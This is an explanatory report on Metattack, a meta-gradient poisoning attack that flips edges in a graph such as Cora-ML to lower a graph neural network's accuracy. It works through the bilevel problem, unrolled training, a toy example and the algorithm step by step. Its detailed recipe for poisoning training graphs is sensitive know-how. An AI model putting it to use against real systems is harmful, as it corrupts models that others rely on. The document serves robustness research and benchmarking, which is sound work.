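# Poisoning a graph before training with gradients taken through the training process

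## Classifying the nodes of a graph, and poisoning it before training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies each node of a graph from the node's own features and those of nearby nodes. The edges determine which nodes are nearby, so anyone who can add or remove edges can change the model's predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, the first poisoning attack designed to lower a GNN's accuracy across a whole graph instead of on one chosen node.

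Attacks like this serve mostly as tests. A researcher poisons a public benchmark graph, trains a model on it and reports how much accuracy the model lost. A proof that no change of a given size can alter a prediction would be stronger evidence, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, describe such guarantees against poisoning as largely underexplored. Their certificate covers an ensemble of models trained on separate parts of the data, which is quite different from an ordinary GNN. For most models, then, an attack is the only measurement available. A large loss shows that the model is fragile, but a small one may just mean that the attack was weak.

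### The graph and the network

One example of node classification is predicting the topics of scientific papers in a citation graph. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation link between two papers, and only a few of the papers have a known topic. Cora-ML, a standard benchmark made of machine-learning papers, has 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges and seven topics in the version that Zügner and Günnemann attack. They reveal the topics of 10% of the papers (281) and hide those of the other 2,529.

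Two matrices hold everything except the labels. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with $A_{uv}=1$ if papers $u$ and $v$ are linked and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. $A$ is symmetric because researchers usually ignore which paper cites which. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper and, for Cora-ML, 2,879 columns that describe the words the paper uses.

The standard GNN is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it computes

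$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A \,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

In the formula, the product $XW^{(0)}$ turns each paper's words into a shorter list of numbers. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces that list with a weighted sum of the paper's own list and its neighbours' lists. The paper's own list is included because adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every paper a link to itself. Two linked papers $u$ and $v$ mix with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where the degree $\tilde d$ is a paper's number of links, including the self-link, and $\tilde D$ holds these degrees. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the second layer repeats the mixing with a new weight matrix $W^{(1)}$. The softmax then converts each row into probabilities over the topics. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ by gradient descent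 to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\ln Z_{v,c_v}$ over the labelled papers $v$ with known topics $c_v$.

Suppose a paper has two neighbours, so that $\tilde d = 3$ and its own words have weight 1/3. Adding a link to an unrelated paper that also had two neighbours raises $\tilde d$ to 4 for both. The paper's own words and those of the unrelated paper now each have weight 1/4, and its old neighbours lose about 13% of their weight. The second layer passes the unrelated paper's words one step further, so the prediction also shifts for papers whose own links did not change. Averaging over neighbours helps a GCN on citation graphs because linked papers tend to share a topic, a property called homophily. A few wrong neighbours can hurt it for the same reason.

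An edge also has an indirect effect, through the weight matrices. Training fits these to the labelled papers as they appear after mixing, so changing the links around those papers changes the learned weights. Because every paper in the graph shares those weights, a poisoning attack can do damage far from the edges it changes.

### Learning settings and kinds of attack

Cora-ML is normally used for transductive learning, where the test nodes, their features and their edges are all present during training and only their labels are missing. In inductive learning, the test nodes join the graph after training, as when a model trained on last year's papers has to label this week's. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that many common benchmark graphs suit transductive learning by design, and that much work on robustness simply adopted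 the same setting. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a re-evaluation of seven attacks that runs to more than 453,000 experiments.

In evasion, the counterpart of poisoning, the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained and stays fixed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) fits both into one formula, in which the attacker seeks bad predictions on the changed graph. The attack is evasion if the model trained on the clean graph, and poisoning if it trained on the changed one. In the transductive setting, a poisoned graph is present during both training and prediction, which makes it hard to separate the damage done at each stage. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) calls evasion unrealistic in this setting because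 a transductive model has to train on the graph it will label, manipulations included.

A global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set, while a targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one chosen node. Jin and colleagues call global attacks "untargeted", and *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) calls them "non-targeted". The definition matters when comparing results, because Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, use "non-targeted" to mean that any wrong class will do, even when the attack is on a single node. Metattack is non-targeted in both senses, since it aims to lower overall accuracy and accepts any wrong class.

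### What the attacker knows and may change

The attacker is usually assumed to have "gray-box" knowledge, which covers the whole graph, all node features and the labels of the training nodes, but not the victim model that will later be trained on the poisoned graph. In Metattack's setting, even the victim's architecture is unknown. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, attacks it, and relies on the poisoned graph also harming the victim model. A white-box attacker would also know the victim's parameters, while a black-box attacker would lack even the training labels and would have to query the model for information.

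*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes gray-box global poisoning as commonly used, and Ngo and colleagues choose gray-box knowledge because it balances realism with the ability to find weaknesses. But this setting still assumes more access to the data than a real attacker might have. For instance, an outsider would rarely see every account and transfer in a bank's transaction graph.

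The budget $\Delta$ caps the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. Either change is called a "flip" because it turns a 0 in $A$ into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers usually state the budget as a percentage of the graph's edges, and 5% of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges is 399 flips. Raw counts are less reliable than percentages because they may refer to edges or to matrix entries. Each flip changes two entries of the symmetric matrix, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$, so the constraint on the poisoned matrix $A'$ is $\|A-A'\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where the norm counts the entries that differ. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues give the same 5% of Cora-ML as 798 changes, which appears to be a count of entries because it is twice 399.

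Whether 399 flips is a small change depends on where they fall. They have 798 endpoints, so they change the links of at most 28% of the papers. But the budget is about 70 times the average paper's 5.68 links. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues object that a purely global budget lets the attacker completely rewire many neighbourhoods, and they propose also capping the changes around each node, which Metattack does not do.

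It does have two other rules, which exist to keep the attack inconspicuous. No node may lose its last edge. And the degree distribution (how many papers have one link, how many have two, and so on) may barely change. The check comes from Nettack, the targeted attack that Zügner and colleagues had published a year earlier. It assumes that the degrees roughly follow a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$, and estimates $\alpha$ three times: on the clean graph, on the poisoned graph and on the degrees of both pooled together. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

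$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(\text{clean}) + \ell(\text{poisoned}) - \ell(\text{pooled})\big],$$

and the attacker may make a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. A large $\Lambda$ would mean that two separate power laws describe the degrees better than one shared law.

The threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.95, meaning that $\Lambda$ would exceed 0.004 in 95% of cases if one drew two large independent samples from the same power law. Zügner and colleagues therefore call the test very conservative. This somewhat overstates its strictness, because a poisoned graph is not an independent sample. At a 5% budget, at least 72% of Cora-ML's papers keep exactly the degree they had. The test also checks only degrees, so a link between two papers on unrelated topics passes as easily as a link between two similar ones. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a person who looked at the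 edges themselves would notice nothing. The degree rule does not seem to weaken the attack much, either. On Citeseer, another citation graph, Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack with and without the rule and found no significant difference in the attack's impact.

### The bilevel problem

Write $G=(A,X)$ for the clean graph, $G'=(A',X)$ for a poisoned one, and $\Phi(G)$ for the set of graphs that respect the budget and both rules. The attacker's problem is

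$$\min_{G'\in\Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes. The attacker's loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ should be low when the trained model does badly on the unlabelled nodes. In practice it is the negative of some classification loss, so minimising $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the same as maximising the classification loss, and papers use both conventions. The attacker does not know the test labels, so $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is only a proxy for the real goal.

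The constraint on the right describes the victim, who trains a model on whatever graph they receive. The attacker has to account for that training when choosing the graph. This makes the problem bilevel, meaning that its constraint is itself an optimisation problem. Evasion is simpler. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) sets out a version in which the weights are trained on the clean graph and stay fixed while the attacker searches, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the inner problem during the search.

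Three features make the bilevel problem hard.

The constraint includes training, so the attacker has to train a model on each candidate graph to evaluate it. The trained weights depend on the graph through many update steps, and for a neural network no simple formula gives the final weights directly.

Edges are discrete, so the attacker cannot change one slightly and see whether the loss improves. Ordinary gradient descent on $A$ would produce a dense matrix of fractional values, which is no longer a citation graph.

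The 2,810 papers of Cora-ML form about 3.9 million pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. The number of ways to choose 399 flips has more than 1,700 digits. Choosing flips one at a time would shrink the search, but at one second per training run, testing every candidate for the first flip would still take over six weeks, and repeating the search for all 399 would take about fifty years.

### Origins of the method

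Metattack replaces trial and error with the meta-gradient, the derivative of the attacker's loss after training with respect to every entry of $A$. The technique comes from hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that a practitioner fixes before training, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights, and people usually chose them by trial and error. *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* (Bengio, 2000) showed how to compute the gradient of a model selection criterion, such as the error on held-out data, with respect to several hyperparameters at once. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) carried the derivatives backwards through the entire training procedure, which made it possible to tune thousands of hyperparameters together.

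Training data influences the final model much as a hyperparameter does, and an attacker can use the same derivative to make the model worse. Early gradient-based poisoning attacks did this for support vector machines and for linear and logistic regression. They replaced the inner training problem with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the optimum, then solved the resulting linear system. Solving it directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights, and the method needs training to reach the optimum accurately, which made it impractical for neural networks.

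In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement of an exact optimum. They ran a limited number of gradient-descent steps, then traced them backwards to obtain the derivative without storing the whole sequence of weights. On Spambase, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error of two linear classifiers up to 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons up to 25%. The models were small and trained on 100 emails. Zügner and Günnemann note that the method had little success against deep networks. The method also treated training examples as independent of one another, whereas the nodes of a graph are not.

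Attacks on GNNs first appeared in 2018. Dai and colleagues attached a coefficient to every pair of nodes, linked or not, which gave them a gradient for every possible edge, but only for a model with fixed weights. Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, did address poisoning. They wrote it as a bilevel problem for a single target node but did not solve that problem directly. Instead, they removed the ReLU from the GCN to get the simpler surrogate $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$, trained it once on the clean graph and froze $W$. Nettack picks the changes that most favour a wrong class for the target under those frozen weights, and a victim model then trains on the modified graph.

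The shortcut works well enough against one node, because a two-layer network's prediction for that node depends directly on a small neighbourhood. But it ignores each edge's effect on the learned weights, through which a few hundred flips might harm the predictions for thousands of papers at once. Metattack keeps the linearised surrogate and the degree test but differentiates through the surrogate's training, so the score for each of the 3.9 million pairs includes the flip's effect on those weights.

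## Computing the gradient of the final loss through training

A citation either exists or does not, so every entry of $A$ is 0 or 1, but the formulas of a GCN also work with fractional values. If $A_{uv}=0.1$, the network still produces predictions, mixing information between papers $u$ and $v$ as though they shared a tenth of a link. Training also still works and ends in slightly different weights. The loss after training therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry of $A$, even at the real graph. Zügner and Günnemann use fractional links only to compute these derivatives, and add or remove only whole links.

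Treating the graph as a hyperparameter just means that the attacker wants to know, for each pair of papers, how the error on held-out data would change if the link between them were slightly stronger and the model were trained again. A practitioner tuning the penalty on large weights wants to know the same thing about a slightly stronger penalty.

Maclaurin and colleagues had already described training data as "just another set of hyperparameters". They started from ten blank images, one for each digit, and used the derivative to adjust all 7,840 pixels until a model trained on those ten images did well on 10,000 others. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) gave a weight to each of 5,000 training images, half of them mislabelled, and used the derivative to lower the weights of the mislabelled ones.

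Below, $\mathcal L$ is the classification loss that the attacker wants to raise, so $\mathcal L=-\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$. A positive slope means that strengthening a link increases this loss. $\mathcal L$ can be any loss that compares the trained model's predictions with a set of labels.

### The surrogate and its training

The surrogate, which Metattack takes over from Nettack, is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. Its two weight matrices therefore multiply into one:

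$$\hat A\,(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}=\hat A^2XW, \qquad f_\theta(A,X)=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW).$$

The only weights left to learn are in $W$, which for Cora-ML has 2,879 rows and 7 columns, or 20,153 numbers. Row $v$ of the matrix $S=\hat A^2X$ is a weighted sum of the word features of all papers within two links of $v$. The surrogate is therefore ordinary logistic regression on word features smoothed over the graph. It combines the features of linked papers just as the full GCN does, so links that harm the surrogate may also harm a victim with a ReLU.

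This simple form shows where the graph enters training. Let the subscript $L$ pick out the rows of the labelled papers, and let $Y_L$ hold their known topics as rows with a single 1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ is

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\alpha\,S_L^{\top}(Z_L-Y_L),$$

where $Z_L$ contains the current predicted probabilities. The graph appears only through $S_L$, which is 281 of the 2,810 rows. A flip can alter those rows only if one of its ends lies within two links of a labelled paper. At a distance of two links the effect is slight, since all that changes is the degree by which the GCN scales that paper's words. A flip at the labelled paper itself brings in a new neighbour's words directly.

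### Unrolling the training steps

The bilevel problem asks for the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the training loss. In practice, as Jin and colleagues note, the attacker usually runs gradient descent for a fixed number of steps $T$ and takes the result as $\theta^*$. That makes the final weights the end of a chain,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1,$$

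and unrolling means applying the chain rule to every link in it. The random starting weights do not depend on the graph, so $d\theta_0/dA=0$. After that, each update depends on $A$ in two ways: the gradient contains $A$ explicitly, and it also contains $\theta_t$, which earlier steps computed from $A$. Differentiating both gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=(I-\alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial A}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A),$$

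where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The last term is the push that the link gives to the weights at this step. The factor $I-\alpha H_t$ carries the earlier pushes forward. Where the training loss curves steeply, gradient descent corrects a displacement quickly and the factor shrinks it. Where the loss is flat, the displacement survives to the end of training.

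Zügner and Günnemann write the recursion more compactly, combining the two terms that contain $\alpha$ into a single derivative of the training gradient with respect to the graph. They note below the formula that this derivative has to include the dependence of $\theta_t$ on the graph. An implementation that holds $\theta_t$ constant will omit the Hessian term and add up only the graph's direct effects on each training step.

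Earlier poisoning attacks solved a linear system instead of unrolling training. They used the fact that, at an exact minimum, $d\theta^*/dA=-H^{-1}\,\partial_A\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to $\theta$. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) reviews a proof that, at a converged solution, unrolling $k$ steps gives the same answer as replacing $H^{-1}$ with the first $k$ terms of a series for $H^{-1}$.

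The surrogate on Cora-ML shows why unrolling is the more convenient of the two. Each labelled paper constrains at most six directions in the space of weights (one fewer than the number of topics), so the 281 labelled papers constrain at most 1,686 of the 20,153 directions. Unless the attacker adds a penalty on large weights, the Hessian is zero in the remaining directions and has no inverse. Many weight matrices then fit the labels equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started and when it stopped. Unrolling still gives a definite gradient because it differentiates the steps that training took.

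### The two terms of the meta-gradient

The loss after training depends on the graph through the mixing of papers at prediction time and through the final weights. The meta-gradient is the sum of the two effects:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dA}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}\bigg|_{\theta_T\ \text{fixed}}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}}_{\text{effect through the weights}}.$$

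An evasion attacker would compute the direct term, to which a link contributes only by changing the predictions for nearby papers. In the second term, $d\theta_T/dA$ comes from the recursion and measures how far the link moves each weight, while $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_T$ measures how much each weight affects the loss over all the papers being evaluated. Keeping only the direct term gives the first-order approximation, a score that takes less compute but ignores the graph's effect on training.

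The second term is easy to forget, even when writing about meta-gradients. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) splits the meta-gradient into the effect of each node's output on the loss and the effect of the link on each node's output. It then states that the second effect is nonzero only when the link lies within that node's receptive field, the part of the graph that feeds into its prediction. This is true for fixed weights, but when the weights depend on the graph, a link can change the output of any node.

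### A three-node example

In a simple example, the model has one weight and the graph starts with no links. Node 1 has feature 1 and target 1, and is the only labelled node. Node 2 has the same feature and target, but its target is not used in training, and the attacker wants to raise its loss. Node 3 has feature $-0.8$. The attacker is considering adding a link of weight $a$ between nodes 1 and 3.

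To keep the arithmetic short, a node's representation is just its own feature plus the weighted feature of its neighbour, with one round of mixing and no scaling by degree. The representations that matter are

$$h_1=1-0.8a,\qquad h_2=1.$$

The model multiplies a representation by a single weight $\theta$, which starts at $\theta_0=0$. The loss is half the squared error, and training consists of one step with learning rate 0.5. The derivative of node 1's loss with respect to the weight is $(\theta_0h_1-1)h_1=-h_1$, so after training

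$$\theta_1=0-0.5\times(-h_1)=0.5-0.4a.$$

Node 2's loss is then

$$\mathcal L(a)=\tfrac12(\theta_1h_2-1)^2=\tfrac12(0.5+0.4a)^2.$$

Without the link, the learned weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The direct term of the meta-gradient is exactly zero, because $h_2$ does not contain $a$: if $\theta_1$ stays at 0.5, nothing that happens between nodes 1 and 3 can affect node 2's prediction. The other term is

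$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_1}\cdot\frac{d\theta_1}{da}=(0.5-1)\times(-0.4)=0.20.$$

So the full meta-gradient is 0.20. Adding the whole link reduces the learned weight to 0.1 and raises the loss to $\tfrac12(0.9)^2=0.405$, an increase of 0.28. The meta-gradient accounts for 0.20 of this increase, and the remaining 0.08 comes from the curvature of the loss between $a=0$ and $a=1$.

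Suppose the attacker links nodes 2 and 3 instead. Node 2 has no label in training, so the learned weight stays at 0.5 and the effect through the weights is zero. But node 2's representation becomes $1-0.8c$ for a link of weight $c$, which gives a direct term of $(0.5-1)\times0.5\times(-0.8)=0.20$. Adding this link also raises the loss to 0.405, so the two links are equally harmful. An attacker who treated the weights as constants would still score this link at 0.20 and the first one at zero.

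With more than one training step, the recursion also multiplies the link's earlier effect on the weight by a factor. Without the link, the Hessian of node 1's loss is $h_1^2=1$, so this factor is $1-0.5=0.5$. The link happens to add no new effect at the second step because the weight is exactly 0.5, so the recursion gives $d\theta_2/da=0.5\times(-0.4)+0=-0.2$. The weight is now 0.75, so the meta-gradient is $(0.75-1)\times(-0.2)=0.05$. Continuing in the same way gives the following values.

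| Training steps | Node 2's loss without the link 1–3 | Meta-gradient | Loss with the link | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.405 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.322 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.008 | −0.013 | 0.249 | 0.241 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 5.567 | 5.567 |

As training proceeds, the same link is harmful, then harmless, then far more harmful. With the link, node 1's representation is only 0.2, so fitting the target requires a weight of 5. The weight climbs slowly towards 5, passing 1, the right value for node 2, at about the eleventh step and reaching 4.34 by step 100. The link's effect therefore depends on training length, and a link chosen for a surrogate that stops early may not harm a victim that trains for longer.

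The meta-gradient column has the wrong sign after three steps, and it is zero after 100 even though adding the link would do enormous damage. The meta-gradient measures the slope at $a=0$, and adding a whole link moves $a$ far from 0. The example exaggerates the problem because node 2's squared error falls to zero and leaves no slope, while cross-entropy on thousands of papers never quite does that. A score from the meta-gradient is still only an estimate of what a flip will do, and the attacker learns the real effect by making the flip and training again.

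### How much the effect through training matters

On real graphs, the effect through the weights seems to determine most of Metattack's choices. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) ran the attack on Citeseer with 10% of the nodes labelled and 5% of the edges flipped. On average, 182 of the 182.5 flips touched at least one labelled node, whereas about four in five randomly chosen pairs would have joined two unlabelled nodes. The surrogate's update rule suggests the same preference, since the graph affects training only through the labelled nodes' rows.

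Yoon and colleagues looked at the two effects separately. The direct change in the surrogate's predictions was about the same size for pairs with and without a labelled node, but the gradients that enter the recursion were much larger for pairs with one. This measure is rough because it adds up the size of a link's effect on the weights, whether or not that effect harms the model. The preference for labelled nodes may make Metattack miss some good links, as they argue, but removing the training term altogether made the attack less effective. When they trained the surrogate once, froze its weights and ran the rest of the attack unchanged, the attack chose more links between unlabelled nodes and lowered the victim model's accuracy by less.

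### Passing the derivative back through 100 steps

The recursion runs forwards, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, so in principle the attacker could compute it during training. Franceschi and colleagues call this forward mode and recommend it when there are few hyperparameters. This attack has about 3.9 million, one per pair of papers. The matrix $d\theta_t/dA$ would have a row for each of the 20,153 weights and a column for each pair, or about 80 billion numbers, which would take up some 320 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

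Reverse mode avoids that matrix by starting from the end. Let $u_T=\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_T$, a vector with one number per weight. The running total for the meta-gradient starts with the direct term. Then, for $t=T-1$ down to 0, the attacker does two things:

$$\text{add}\quad -\alpha\,u_{t+1}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial A}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)\quad\text{to the total},\qquad\text{and set}\quad u_t=(I-\alpha H_t)\,u_{t+1}.$$

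The vector $u_{t+1}$ records how much a small change in the weights after step $t$ would alter the final loss. Multiplying it by the push at step $t$ gives that step's contribution for every pair at once. Both operations multiply a vector by a matrix of second derivatives, but the attacker doesn't have to write out either matrix. Maclaurin and colleagues take the dot product of the gradient and the vector, then differentiate the resulting number. The computing time then grows with the number of steps, as it does for training.

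One training run and one backward pass therefore give the attacker a slope for each of the 3.9 million pairs. However, the attacker has to keep the whole sequence of $\theta_t$ in memory, because the backward pass uses $\theta_t$ at every step.

Zügner and Günnemann train the surrogate for 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one. To handle momentum, Franceschi and colleagues combine the weights and velocity into a single state and apply the same recursion to it, leaving the rest of the derivation unchanged.

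DeepRobust, a library of graph attacks and defences that a tester is likely to use, defaults to 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Its example surrogate has no ReLU but keeps two weight matrices with 16 hidden units between them. Since 16 is more than the seven topics of Cora-ML, that model can represent every prediction rule that a single $W$ can. But gradient descent takes a different path when it trains two matrices, and the meta-gradient depends on that path. Yoon and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for their analysis, a tenth of DeepRobust's default. Two reports of "Metattack at 5%" may therefore use different gradients, so a careful report gives the number of steps, learning rate, momentum and form of the surrogate.

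### Algorithm 1, line by line

Zügner and Günnemann give the complete attack as Algorithm 1. The version below uses this report's notation, with $A'$ for the poisoned matrix.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph with the known labels, and record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes. These pseudo-labels stand in for the true labels in the attacker's loss.
2. Set $A'$ equal to $A$.
3. Draw new random starting weights $\theta_0$.
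4. Train the surrogate on $A'$ for $T$ steps, using only the known labels.
5. Compute the loss of the trained surrogate on the unlabelled nodes, and backpropagate it through all $T$ steps to every entry of $A'$.
6. Multiply each entry of the result by $1-2A'_{uv}$ to get a score for flipping that pair.
7. Find the pair with the highest score among those that the rules allow, and flip it in $A'$.
8. Return to line 3, and stop when $A'$ differs from $A$ in $2\Delta$ entries.

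At a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the loop runs 399 times and takes 39,900 training steps, each with its backward counterpart.

Line 6 multiplies the gradient by $1-2A'_{uv}$, which is 1 for an absent link and $-1$ for a present one, because an existing link can only get weaker. Suppose the link between nodes 1 and 3 in the example already existed. At $a=1$ the slope of node 2's loss is $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, so strengthening the link would do more damage. But the attacker can only remove it, which would lower the loss from 0.405 to 0.125. The link therefore scores $-0.36$ and goes to the bottom of the list. Yoon and colleagues describe the rule as taking the largest absolute value of the meta-gradient, which, read literally, would put this link near the top. Peng and Xu describe it more exactly, as adding the absent link with the most positive gradient or removing the present link with the most negative.

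The sign can also be wrong at line 5. Zügner and Günnemann state the bilevel problem as minimising $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$, the negative of a classification loss, and their general formula for the score uses the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$. Taking the maximum of that score would select the links that help the model most. Algorithm 1 instead differentiates the classification loss itself, so taking the maximum is correct, and their poster also writes the whole problem as a maximisation. Anyone reimplementing the attack can catch a sign error by checking that the surrogate's loss on the unlabelled nodes tends to rise over the first few flips.

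A GitHub post by Leirunlin (2023), *A possible solution to OOM in Metattack*, quotes the library function that scores the pairs in line 7. The function first subtracts the smallest score from all of them, so that the lowest becomes zero, and then multiplies the scores of forbidden pairs by zero. Without the subtraction, a forbidden pair with a score of zero would rank above any permitted pair with a negative score.

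The stopping rule in line 8 counts differences from the clean graph, not flips. The algorithm can undo an earlier flip, which lowers the count and frees that part of the budget. The paper's main text instead describes $\Delta$ updates, which is equivalent only if the attack never undoes a flip.

### Why the attacker retrains after every flip

Lines 3 to 5 take by far the most computation in the loop. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) gives retraining from scratch as a main reason why such attacks have difficulty with large graphs. The lines are repeated for each flip, rather than run once to pick the 399 highest scores, because each score applies only to adding one link to the current graph, and the first flip changes both the graph and the weights that training would produce.

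The three-node example shows how much the scores can change after one added link. With a node 4, also with feature $-0.8$, and a single training step again, the links 1–3, 1–4 and 2–3 all start with a meta-gradient of 0.20, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. If the attacker adds 1–3 and retrains, the learned weight falls to 0.1. The meta-gradient of 1–4 rises to 0.36, because node 2's error is now larger and a further drop in the weight would raise the loss more. The meta-gradient of 2–3 falls to 0.072, because this link works by changing node 2's representation, which the model now multiplies by a much smaller weight. Adding 1–4 would now raise the loss by 0.44 and adding 2–3 by only 0.075, even though their original scores were equal.

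In a citation graph, added links also interact through the papers' degrees. Each link added to a paper raises the paper's degree, which reduces the weight of the next link. An attack that follows a fixed ranking could therefore use much of its budget on one paper, even though the first few new links had already caused most of the damage.

Yoon and colleagues' frozen-weights experiment is consistent with this, but it does not show how much retraining contributes by itself. Freezing the weights removes the training term from the gradient and also stops the surrogate from adapting to the poisoned graph, and either could explain the weaker attack. Separating the two effects would require keeping the full meta-gradient and retraining only after every ten or fifty flips.

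In each round, the attacker draws new starting weights and retrains on the changed graph, but keeps the pseudo-labels from line 1. Peng and Xu argue that these labels become stale as the graph becomes less like the one used to produce them, which limits how much a more accurate gradient can help.

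## Choosing the loss the attacker maximises

Even an attacker who knew the test labels could not use the number of misclassified test papers as the loss, because this count stays constant until a prediction changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Line 5 of Algorithm 1 therefore differentiates a substitute loss. To define it, the attacker must choose which nodes and labels to evaluate and which function to apply to the predictions.

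### Training labels or pseudo-labels

The simplest option, which Zügner and Günnemann call Meta-Train, is to maximise the training loss. The attacker can compute this loss because they know the topics of the 281 labelled papers, and a model that cannot fit its own training data will probably do badly on other data too. But an overfitted model has a low training loss and still generalises poorly, so Meta-Train can miss flips that harm generalisation without raising the training loss.

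The three-node example from the previous section shows how much the two losses can differ. After 100 training steps with the link 1–3 in place, the weight has grown until it nearly fits node 1, whose training loss is 0.009. The loss on node 2, which the attacker cares about, is 5.57. Measured by Meta-Train's loss, there would be almost no damage. Meta-Train would also give the link 2–3 a score of exactly zero, because node 1's loss does not depend on that link.

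Meta-Self, the version in Algorithm 1, evaluates the unlabelled papers against their pseudo-labels instead. If $\hat c_v$ is the pseudo-label of paper $v$, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{self}}=-\sum_{v\in U}\ln Z_{v,\hat c_v},$$

where $U$ is the set of unlabelled papers. Zügner and Günnemann call this self-learning, a term that usually means adding pseudo-labels to the training set. Here they never enter training and serve only to estimate how badly the surrogate generalises.

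Some pseudo-labels are wrong. A GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph misclassifies 16.6% of the unlabelled papers, so if the surrogate does about as well, roughly 420 of the 2,529 pseudo-labels are incorrect. For those papers, the attack pushes the prediction away from an already wrong topic. This achieves nothing for the attacker and may correct the prediction.

To measure how much this weakens the attack, Zügner and Günnemann also ran it with the true test labels in the loss. No gray-box attacker could run this "oracle" version, but it serves as a reference point. The table gives the misclassification rate, in per cent, of a GCN trained on the poisoned graph.

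| Graph and budget | Meta-Train | Meta-Self | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 1% | 16.2 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Cora-ML, 5% | 22.0 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| Cora-ML, 10% | 37.3 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Citeseer, 1% | 28.3 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Citeseer, 5% | 30.3 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Citeseer, 10% | 31.8 | 38.6 | 40.1 |

Meta-Self is the better default at small budgets. In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on four graphs at budgets of 3% and 5%. Meta-Self lowered a GCN's accuracy more than Meta-Train in all eight cases. On Citeseer at 5%, accuracy fell to 60.4% with Meta-Self and 65.5% with Meta-Train.

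At a 10% budget, the order on Cora-ML reverses and Meta-Train does more damage than Meta-Self, as it does on PolBlogs, a network of linked political blogs. This is possibly because 798 flips is nearly three for every labelled paper in Cora-ML, enough to spoil most of the training set directly, which may make the training loss a better guide to the damage. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and Meta-Self stays well ahead on Citeseer at the same budget.

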